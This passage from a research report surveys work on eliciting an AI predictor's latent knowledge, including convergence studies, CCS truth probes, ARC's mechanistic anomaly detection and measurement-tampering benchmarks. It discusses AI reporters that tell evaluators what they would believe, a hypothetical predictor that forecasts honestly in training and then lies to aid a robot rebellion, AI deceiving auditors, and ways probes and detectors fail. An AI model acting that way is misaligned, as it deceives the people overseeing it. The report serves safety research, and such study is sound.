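Their main test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Stronger language models had higher scores.

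*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact of model size. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give wide networks positive scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recomputed the scores each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

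Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the overlap between lists of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

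The correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the trend in global similarity can disappear because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, and that whether networks converge globally is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in the kind of thing they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

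The surviving local agreement may also be less detailed than it sounds. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, and with so few images to choose from, an item's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The share of neighbours that one vision model and one language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models that work with the same kind of data still shared between 35% and 62%. When Koepke and colleagues instead always counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew.

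Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When compared using benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent models' agreement with vision models levelled off instead of continuing the earlier trend. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

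Their measurements on ImageNet, a set of images sorted into categories, support this less clearly. Within a category, agreement between vision and language models on the order of similarities was 77–85% of the agreement among vision models. For the averages of whole categories, the score was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. On these figures, agreement between vision and language models falls short by about as much between categories as within them.

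Sharing broad categories isn't enough for the vault's owner, who has to distinguish a diamond from a good fake and recognise a theft even when the video appears to show none. Agreement on ordinary inputs may also not extend to strange ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same neighbours for one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. A claim of convergence therefore has to specify what counts as the same representation and for which inputs, and in ELK the inputs that matter are the plans that nobody can label.

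Networks can also be similar without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. A high score therefore doesn't show that training has led two networks to the same concepts.

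*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem, since similarity between two networks doesn't establish what either represents. Two networks trained on the same videos could both have a variable for "diamond or convincing recording", and the values could match perfectly without helping the owner.

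Most of these experiments compare networks that represent images or text, while ELK's predictor forecasts the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to such predictors and describes the area as largely unexplored.

### Translation without paired examples

Translating between two models' representations is harder than measuring how similar they are. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator between text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent passages of text. Their method, vec2vec, uses a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts, so it has no pairs of embeddings of the same passage.

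The system maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space and out again. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings in the target space. It also requires an embedding to return to its starting point after a round trip, and pairs of embeddings to keep their similarity after translation. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these parts of the training in a test on one pair of models, the translator failed.

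On new texts from the same source, some translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true embedding, where 1 is a perfect match. For several pairs of models, the translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates essentially every time. For the worst pair, this happened 82% of the time. Results were much less reliable on medical records, where the figure ranged from 1% to 100%. For CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

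This is the closest experimental parallel to finding a translation map from structure alone, and it shows that such a search can succeed without labels. However, the two models had learned from similar text with similar objectives. Each embedding also summarises a passage available in full to both models, so the experiment doesn't test the case where one model detects something hidden from the other, such as a screen.

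This method would also require a million examples of human mental states in numerical form. The states of a language model trained on human writing could be used instead, but they would reflect what people say about a scene as well as what their words refer to. If the translator matched the predictor's states to the language model's, it might find the variable for what people would say about the diamond.

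### Concepts that people lack

Chess has provided evidence both for and against shared concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for human-like play. The 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Sharing the rules and the board with people seems to have been enough for AlphaZero to develop many of the same concepts.

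Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal space along which the program's chosen line of play scores higher than the lines it rejected. They kept a concept only if example positions helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the full program in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because directions drawn from human games could describe them at least as well as directions drawn from AlphaZero's games.

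Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

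The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. All four saw the solutions, so no comparison group showed how much they would have improved without them. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may partly have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They also found the concepts hard to describe. They describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

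A machine that has concepts people lack may still have all the concepts people use, and narrow elicitation needs only the latter. Even if AlphaZero had a thousand concepts that no grandmaster has, a reporter could still say truthfully whether White is ahead on material. The unfamiliar concepts matter when they affect the answer to a familiar question. If a plan uses one of them to steal the diamond, the pedestal is still left empty, and the translation map has to recognise this from a state that the predictor may encode mostly in concepts people have never used.

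## Criteria based on consistency or on mechanism

A trainer might avoid matching concepts by looking for properties that distinguish knowledge in general. For example, beliefs about the facts should not contradict each other. A predictor should also reach the forecast "diamond on camera" by one computation when the diamond is there and by another when a screen hides the theft. A trainer can state both criteria without describing how people think. Both require access to the predictor's internal state, so Friedl and colleagues' theorem about feedback on behaviour doesn't rule them out.

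### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a language model's activations along which statements and their negations get opposite values. It doesn't use labels or the model's answers.

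CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from it: x⁺, which ends with "Yes", and x⁻, which ends with "No". The language model processes both. Their activations differ partly just because the last words differ, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts each result into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

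[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term, the square of the smaller probability, measures confidence and is zero only if the probe is certain that at least one of the texts is false. Both terms are needed because a probe could make the consistency term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, or the confidence term zero by giving 0 to everything.

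A probe that gives 0.9 to one text and 0.2 to the other has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if the probe gives both texts 0.5, and 1 if it gives both 0. It is zero only if one text gets 1 and the other gets 0. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%.

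This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the method finds what a model knows even when its answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues found similar behaviour when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the model may have been reacting to an unfamiliar format rather than imitating mistakes. They also got 70.1% accuracy by taking the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. That method has no consistency term, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little to the result.

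### Opinions that obey negation

A person who believes that the diamond is safe also disbelieves that it is gone, so human opinions can be consistent under negation, just as facts are. Many other features are too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimize the CCS loss. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question by any rule, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments, all with zero loss.

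They also proved that, for any chosen set of questions, replacing both of a probe's probabilities with one minus their values leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. The two theorems show that if CCS finds the truth, something other than its loss is responsible, such as the choice of prompt or how prominent truth is in the activations. They don't show that a linear probe can represent every feature they cover or that training will find a bad one.

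Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to film reviews and giving them to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They first ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, 50%, and many CCS probes instead identified the added word every time. The researchers then added a sentence giving the opinion, also chosen at random, of Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the review itself.

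In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt didn't state Alice's opinion about the text, but the examples showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. When the topic was a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods without a consistency term remained accurate here.

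Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film reviews, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the last word of the text. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, since the probe has to combine the topic with what the examples show about Alice.

In the vault example, the CCS loss can favour the human simulator over the direct translator. After the thief puts up the recording, the direct translator assigns probability 0.05 to the diamond being in the room and 0.95 to its being gone. Its consistency term is zero and its confidence term is 0.05², so its loss is 0.0025. The human simulator assigns 0.9999 and 0.0001, so its loss is 0.00000001. The direct translator's loss is 250,000 times as large because the loss is lower for more certain answers, and the deceived viewer is more certain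 than the predictor.

Testing a reporter against more laws of logic and probability might help if people's beliefs broke those laws. People do sometimes judge "A and B" to be more likely than A, and a strict enough test would catch a reporter that copied this mistake. But a simulator of a careful reasoner would pass. In ARC's model, people reason with a Bayes net, so apart from approximation errors, their beliefs obey the laws of probability just as the predictor's do. Farquhar and colleagues expect any capable language model to represent people's beliefs, because this helps it predict what they write.

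Collin Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, including the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Even if the list contained only truth and human belief, the vault's owner would need the right answer to a question on which they differ to choose between them.

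### Truth probes since 2025

Researchers have continued to revise CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) pointed out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed. It sorted the pairs of texts into clusters and normalised each cluster separately, which should remove distractions such as Alice's opinion. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recast the search as an eigenproblem, a standard problem in linear algebra.

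Canavan and colleagues found in 2026 that the difficulty persists across a range of methods, and their limited trials of cluster normalisation didn't change this. In one test, a language model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changes in style had much less effect. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

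In a test that used political statements without artificial additions, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The methods also scored political opinions about as confidently as maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, since people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

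Probes trained on labels have done better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that these probes generalised reasonably well with limited supervision, and describes them as a promising approach to ELK. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier probe that detects deception by Llama 3.3 70B in role-play. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. But in such experiments the researchers know which answers are deceptive.

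That knowledge matters because a model that always complies gives the answer it represents as true, so a probe trained only on its compliant answers can't distinguish what the model says from what it represents as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) addressed this in a game about a secret bit by including labelled deceptive examples in the probe's training data. The paper acknowledges that people monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have no such examples. It also shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not that the model still uses the bit as a belief. Reading a stated fact is also different from reading an inference, such as a predictor's conclusion that the thief took the diamond.

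### Why a reporter is consistent

ARC concluded in 2021 that bad reporters could probably pass consistency checks. In an appendix to its report, ARC suggested asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. For instance, people expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's own variables are related in that way, while the human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a set of beliefs that together make sense of the video.

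A reason in this sense is a way to verify that the reporter's answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check whether the answers agree. A much shorter reason exists if one neuron represents the diamond being there at minute 10, another represents it being there at minute 11, and a strong connection links them. Trainers could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or a reason that depends on the predictor rather than the reporter. ARC had no definition of either preference.

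It also considered treating a reason for consistency as evidence that the person and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainer starts with odds of a million to one against this hypothesis, then finds a reason for consistency that is a billion times as likely under the hypothesis as for a random reporter. The odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour. Consistency is much weaker evidence when the reporter is a human simulator, because the simulator's search would have found beliefs that fit together anyway.

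ARC called this probably its most promising approach to ELK, but unfortunately vague. By November 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on a version of it.

### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

That version is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano described for the Alignment Research Center in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It begins with a set of trusted cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. The predictor's forecasts for these cases follow a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree with each other, and the object hardly changes from one frame to the next.

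The next step is to explain the pattern from the predictor's weights and the kinds of input it receives. The predictor's training could also explain the pattern, since it rewarded accurate forecasts of a world that contains a diamond, but that would not show how the computation works. The explanation depends on the predictor. A simple one might have a variable for each object and assume that objects persist, while a more detailed one might calculate that light keeps reflecting in the same way from a stable arrangement of atoms.

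The planner now proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera. The detector checks whether the normal explanation still accounts for this forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. It also fails if the robber tampers with the camera, because the light from the pedestal no longer determines the picture.

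This method does not require anyone to find the predictor's variable for the diamond. ARC suggests a test in the Game of Life with two sensors, where a single glider sets off both in every training case. The detector should flag a case where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors at the right times, and it could do so without a table of cell patterns.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants a heuristic explanation, an argument that estimates a large network's behaviour from its structure and that further arguments can revise. It doesn't expect anyone to prove that the network will forecast a stable diamond. Heuristic arguments rely on a presumption of independence, meaning that quantities count as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

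Suppose each of two cameras shows a diamond in 90% of a predictor's forecasts. If the cameras were independent, both would show one in 81% of forecasts. If both actually show one in 90%, the other 9 percentage points need explaining. An explanation might trace them to one part of the computation that affects both images. An estimate of how often both cameras show a diamond should come to about 90% once it includes this connection.

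Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, one of Christiano's co-authors on the ELK report, about this work. They discussed the hope that formalising such reasoning would give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. They also treated the relation between anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem, since that definition would not settle which anomalies are bad.

A real explanation will include many causes, and perhaps some tampering that the trainers missed. Suppose the diamond looks safe in 94% of the training cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 5.99% because a lock stopped a thief, and in 0.01% because of tampering. The trainers don't know which causes are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 0.1% of the cases. Their detector therefore considers every set of causes that accounts for at least 99.9% of the cases, and accepts a new case only if all these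 sets explain it. Every such set includes the lock, so the detector accepts a case where the lock stops a thief. It flags tampering because the other two causes are enough to reach 99.9%.

But if thieves are rare in training, the lock might account for only 0.05% of the cases and the absence of thieves for 99.94%. The absence of thieves is then enough by itself, and the detector flags the lock just as it would flag tampering. This is a serious weakness, because the owner wants the AI to find defences that nobody has thought of. A commenter, Vaniver, raised this objection to the Alignment Research Center's proposal, arguing that in the typical important case people want the AI to do things for unusual reasons.

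ARC's most interesting response uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond's safety affects both the plate and the camera in the usual way. If a robber tampers with the two sensors separately, the readings are the same, but the diamond's safety is not their common cause. The detector would look for the earliest point where the normal causal histories of the two readings meet, and accept any readings whose causes pass through that point.

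This could work against a robber who tampers with each sensor, but a good fake of the right weight is harder to exclude. With a fake, the camera and plate readings still have a common cause, which is the presence on the pedestal of something that looks and weighs like a diamond. If the predictor has a variable for this, the histories of the two readings may meet at that variable rather than at the diamond. More sensors would make the target more specific, but someone has to choose them.

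### What people still have to supply

Human concepts enter through the choice of sensors, as they did through the choice of observables for natural latents. If the trainers used the owner's report to the insurer and call to the police as the two sensors, the same procedure would protect the owner's *belief* about the diamond.

People also choose the trusted cases, so they need to know something about their own reliability. If viewers often miss a certain kind of tampering, it may enter the training set often enough to count as normal. The trainers need only some cases simple enough that people are almost never wrong about them, not a full account of how people form beliefs from evidence.

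Someone must also decide which differences of mechanism matter. The diamond's atoms normally stay in place because they resist small disturbances. That explanation fails if a robber replaces the diamond with a copy that is identical down to the position of every atom, but the owner might not mind. A new type of camera, or a lamp that lights the room with infrared at night, would also change how the picture is produced. The model's weights contain no information about which of these changes the owner cares about.

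It can even be unclear whether two mechanisms differ. In another example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a predictor has the goal of producing paperclips. It forecasts accurately in training to survive, and later gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes to detect the change by looking at what makes the forecasts vary, which is the predictor's beliefs about the world in training and its strategy later. This is a reasonable level at which to describe the reasons for the forecasts, but a description at the level of the predictor's goal would show no change.

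So the standard of correctness still depends on people, who choose the cases and sensors and decide which differences to ignore. The detector itself needn't represent people. It would work the same way if the sensor were a set of automated tests, or a person who writes a report on what they see. The detector does less than the direct translator, since it can raise an alarm about a plan but can't tell the owner where the diamond went.

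### Experiments on tampering and anomalies

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for this kind of detector. Each contains trusted examples, where several measurements all match the truth, and untrusted ones, where they sometimes don't. The detector sees the measurements but never the correct labels for the untrusted examples. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

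One dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three measurements check the hardness of the contents, their shine, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive. A model that learns to predict the measurements is an evaluation simulator, with no human belief to simulate.

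One of the more successful techniques uses failed tampering. If only some of the measurements are positive, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such conflicts, hoping it would also respond to tampering that fooled every measurement. On the vault programs, this technique and three others beat the simple baselines. The paper's text says that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the correct labels, but its summary table lists all four as coming close.

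Results on the other datasets were weaker. In stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors, the conflict probe did best but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank deception above real success. On a dataset of programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and a probe trained on correct labels. Even that probe did poorly, so the model may not have represented whether the programs were correct.

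Other researchers have tested anomaly detectors on models with two known ways of answering. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes "quirky" models that answer as accurately as they can when the prompt begins with "Alice" and use an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob". The detector has to flag when the model switches between the two. This resembles the switch from translating to simulating a fallible person, although here the experimenters trained both mechanisms into the model and know which is in use. In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

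These detectors look for unusual activations and don't use heuristic explanations, so their mixed results are only indirect evidence about the proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2022 ARC divided its remaining work into defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for real models. It thought there was a good chance that the last step would be impossible. ARC still works on such explanations, but a tampering detector is now only an optional part of its programme.

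## Whether an AI without human models escapes the problem

So far, this report has assumed that the predictor can learn about people. Developers could instead build a predictor with extensive knowledge of science and engineering but no model of people for a reporter to imitate.

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urged safety researchers to put more work into systems without human models. Their definition of a human model includes anything that learns what people want from what they say, do or approve of, and anything that imitates other parts of human thinking. One example is a model that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome from a description of it. The SmartVault contains a model like this even before anyone adds a reporter, because its planner looks for videos with a high predicted rating.

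### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and engineers first test the AI on data from invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. What the AI knows about the engineers determines how much these results should reassure them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an AI's designs are good and look good, and another 2% are bad but look good. A design that looks good then has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being good. An AI that has learned what engineers approve of can produce many more bad designs that look good. If these make up 30% of its designs, and the good ones stay at 10%, the chance falls to 10/40, or 25%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. The student's score rises but becomes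 a poorer measure of how well they know the subject.

Leaving human models out of an AI weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Engineers who reject every visibly flawed design, and adjust the AI until they see no more flaws, are still selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a human model inside the system, which acts more often. They also argue that an AI with a good model of human psychology could manipulate people more easily.

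STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use interpretability tools to check that the model represents nothing else. This may not be enough, because a model that represents only these problems could still create other models that represent people.

For ELK, the benefit of a predictor without human models is that the reporter has none to reuse. Suppose the translator takes 10,000 bits, and a human simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people takes 1,000. A penalty on length then favours the simulator. If the predictor has no model of people, the simulator has to include its own model of how people judge. If that brings the simulator to 30,000 bits, the penalty favours the translator, but if it brings it to only 4,000, the penalty still favours the simulator. So with this penalty, removing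 people from the predictor changes the result only when the translator is longer than a simulator that reuses the predictor's model but shorter than one that includes its own.

### Mind-blindness

An entry that received an honourable mention in ARC's 2022 contest proposed "mind-blindness", which leaves the predictor's knowledge of people intact but tries to keep it out of the reporter. The trainers deliberately build a human simulator, which learns to use the predictor's state to predict a person's answer to a question about what that person believes. A detector then tries to predict the simulator's internal activations from the reporter's. The reporter learns to answer questions correctly while making the detector fail, so it should lose any internal state that would help to simulate a person.

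The entry concedes that a devious reporter could keep its knowledge out of its answers and have weights that don't look like a simulator's. It assumes that a simulation is harder to hide while the reporter is running it on actual inputs. ARC's counterexample of a scrambled simulator applies here too.

Another difficulty is that the penalty also affects the translator. In the three-variable net for the vault, a viewer who goes by the picture is wrong only 0.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.05), so anyone who knows whether the diamond is there can predict the viewer's answer 99.5% of the time. If the detector had to predict only answers, an accurate translator could hardly avoid helping it.

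Predicting activations is a better test, because a simulator also has to represent intermediate steps, such as how suspicious the viewer is. But the trainers would need a penalty strong enough to remove those steps without damaging the reporter's knowledge of the diamond.

### A reporter that learns about people from its labels

In an appendix to its 2021 report, ARC discussed reporters that reuse the predictor's model of humans. It thought that training the reporter and predictor together would make reuse almost inevitable. But preventing reuse alone doesn't stop the reporter from learning its own model of humans, which can still be simpler than the translation map. To prevent that too, trainers would need to rely on something other than simplicity. In most other respects the two kinds of simulator behave alike, so ARC treated the simulator that learns its own model as the harder case and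 avoided techniques that work only against reuse.

ARC's reply might seem weakest in a narrow domain with few questions and no people in the predictor's data. In an invented example from drug screening, a predictor learns from simulations of molecules and from instrument readings of a dye that lights up when a compound blocks a certain enzyme. Chemists ask only whether a compound blocks the enzyme. They label the training cases by the dye's brightness, using compounds they know well enough to be sure the labels are right.

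A reporter can imitate the chemists with almost no model of their psychology, by answering "yes" whenever the reading is above a threshold. However, some compounds glow by themselves, which causes false positives in real drug screening. A planner can find such a compound without any knowledge of chemists, because it only has to search for bright readings. The predictor may have inferred that the enzyme is still active, but the reporter will answer "yes".

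The narrow domain shortens both the human simulator and the translator. If the predictor lists every atom's position in a fixed order, the translator may only have to check whether the compound sits in the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens, and could be nearly as short as the threshold rule. If the predictor uses less familiar variables, the translator could be much longer. The example therefore doesn't refute ARC's reply, but it also doesn't show that the simulator will always be shorter. Chemists who combined many measurements in idiosyncratic ways would be harder to imitate than chemists who applied a threshold.

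A narrow domain avoids the problem if the evaluator never makes mistakes. Suppose the question is whether a formal proof is valid, and a proof checker supplies the labels. A reporter that imitates the checker will always be right, but the checker can already answer the question, so nobody needs ELK for it.

A STEM AI could answer only formally specified questions, but the owner of the vault would then have to turn "Is the diamond safe?" into a formal specification. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to see how to automate this step without modelling people. They also note that some tasks, such as designing a transit system for people to use, involve people from the start, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers.

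They conclude that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. The drug-screening system does neither, because its predictor leaves people out but its reporter, trained on chemists' labels, learns a crude model of how the chemists judge.

### Using a model of the evaluator

Trainers could use an explicit, accurate model of the human evaluator to find cases where an honest reporter and a human simulator would disagree. They would train this model to predict people's answers, including their mistakes, and compare its predictions with a candidate reporter's answers. They could then reserve expensive checks for the disagreements, for instance by carrying out the plan in a copy of the vault and opening it.

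In the three-variable net, a perfectly informed translator disagrees with the viewer in 0.5% of cases. Trainers who opened vaults at random would need about 200 attempts on average to find such a case, but they could find these cases without opening any vaults by comparing the candidate's answers with those of the model of the viewer. If the two agreed in all of 1,000 random cases, the trainers would have good reason to reject the candidate, because a translator would have only about a 0.7% chance of agreeing every time (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

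Disagreement with the viewer is much weaker evidence that a reporter is honest, because a simulator of a better-informed person would also disagree, and so would a reporter that used the predictor's state as a random seed. The trainers' model of people also has to be accurate in the cases where people are wrong, which are the hardest cases for the trainers to recognise.

A scheme that predates ARC's report would use the predictor's own model of people to offset the added complexity of the translator. The network has two output heads, one that translates and one that predicts people's answers. Training can be pictured in two stages. The first fills in both heads and half of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions.

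Suppose the world model takes N bits, the translating head 10,000 and the simulating head 1,000. An ordinary simulator takes N + 1,000 bits, while a network with both heads takes N + 11,000. But the translating head specifies how to use words correctly, and in most possible models of people, people would use words differently. If only one model in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes the heads agree, requiring agreement supplies 10,000 bits of information about people that the network no longer has to store. The total falls to N + 1,000, the same as for the simulator.

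This only restores the tie. To break it, the scheme adds questions that ordinary labellers get wrong and a more careful process gets right. It also depends on assumptions that its author called somewhat heroic. A predictor that contained no people would have no facts about people to compress, so the translator would still take the full 10,000 bits. Removing people from the predictor could therefore make honest reporting harder in this case. ARC later expected that exploiting a shared human model would generally, at best, reduce the problem to the case where the predictor contains no people.

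*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the human model but separating it from the facts. Before training, the system would convert documents into true-or-false statements and record most of them as claims somebody made, with the source and date. It would state something as a fact only if it came from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof, or if it was a hypothesis for the predictor to assess. The predictor would then estimate the probability of each statement given all the data. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the aim as evaluating people's claims without automatically accepting them.

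In the vault example, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the owner said that the diamond is on the pedestal" would be separate variables. The predictor would need a model of the owner to explain the second, but it could answer differently about the first. The human simulator's answer would then be the answer to a question about the owner.

Labelling a statement as a fact doesn't determine what it refers to. If the data contain people's claims about diamonds and very few direct measurements, a variable for "looks like a diamond to the owner" could explain the claims very well. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the whole pattern of evidence, not just the wording, has to determine a statement's meaning. They specify what the conversion must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

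### Training on descriptions of evaluators

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also uses what a model knows about evaluators, and tests this in two small experiments. Each training example includes a plain-language description of whoever judges the answer. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The hope is that the model will link its mistakes in training to the flaws of the evaluators described there, and stop making those mistakes when the description changes.

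The first experiment concerned political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to political prompts from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on these responses, one with the correct viewpoint in the prompt, one with a random viewpoint and one with none. They then gave each version new prompts that included a description of an unbiased evaluator. This description had not appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.8% of the responses even-handed for the version trained with correct viewpoints, 49.4% for the one with random viewpoints and 49.8% for the one with none.

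The model that had never trained on the biased responses scored 82.0%, so the labels undid only part of the harm. The judge also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training data, and the paper treats the result as evidence only of the effect's direction. In any case, even-handedness isn't a fact the model could know and conceal.

The second experiment is closer to ELK. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting one. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. The prompt gave s as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. In testing, the level was 0%, which had never occurred in training.

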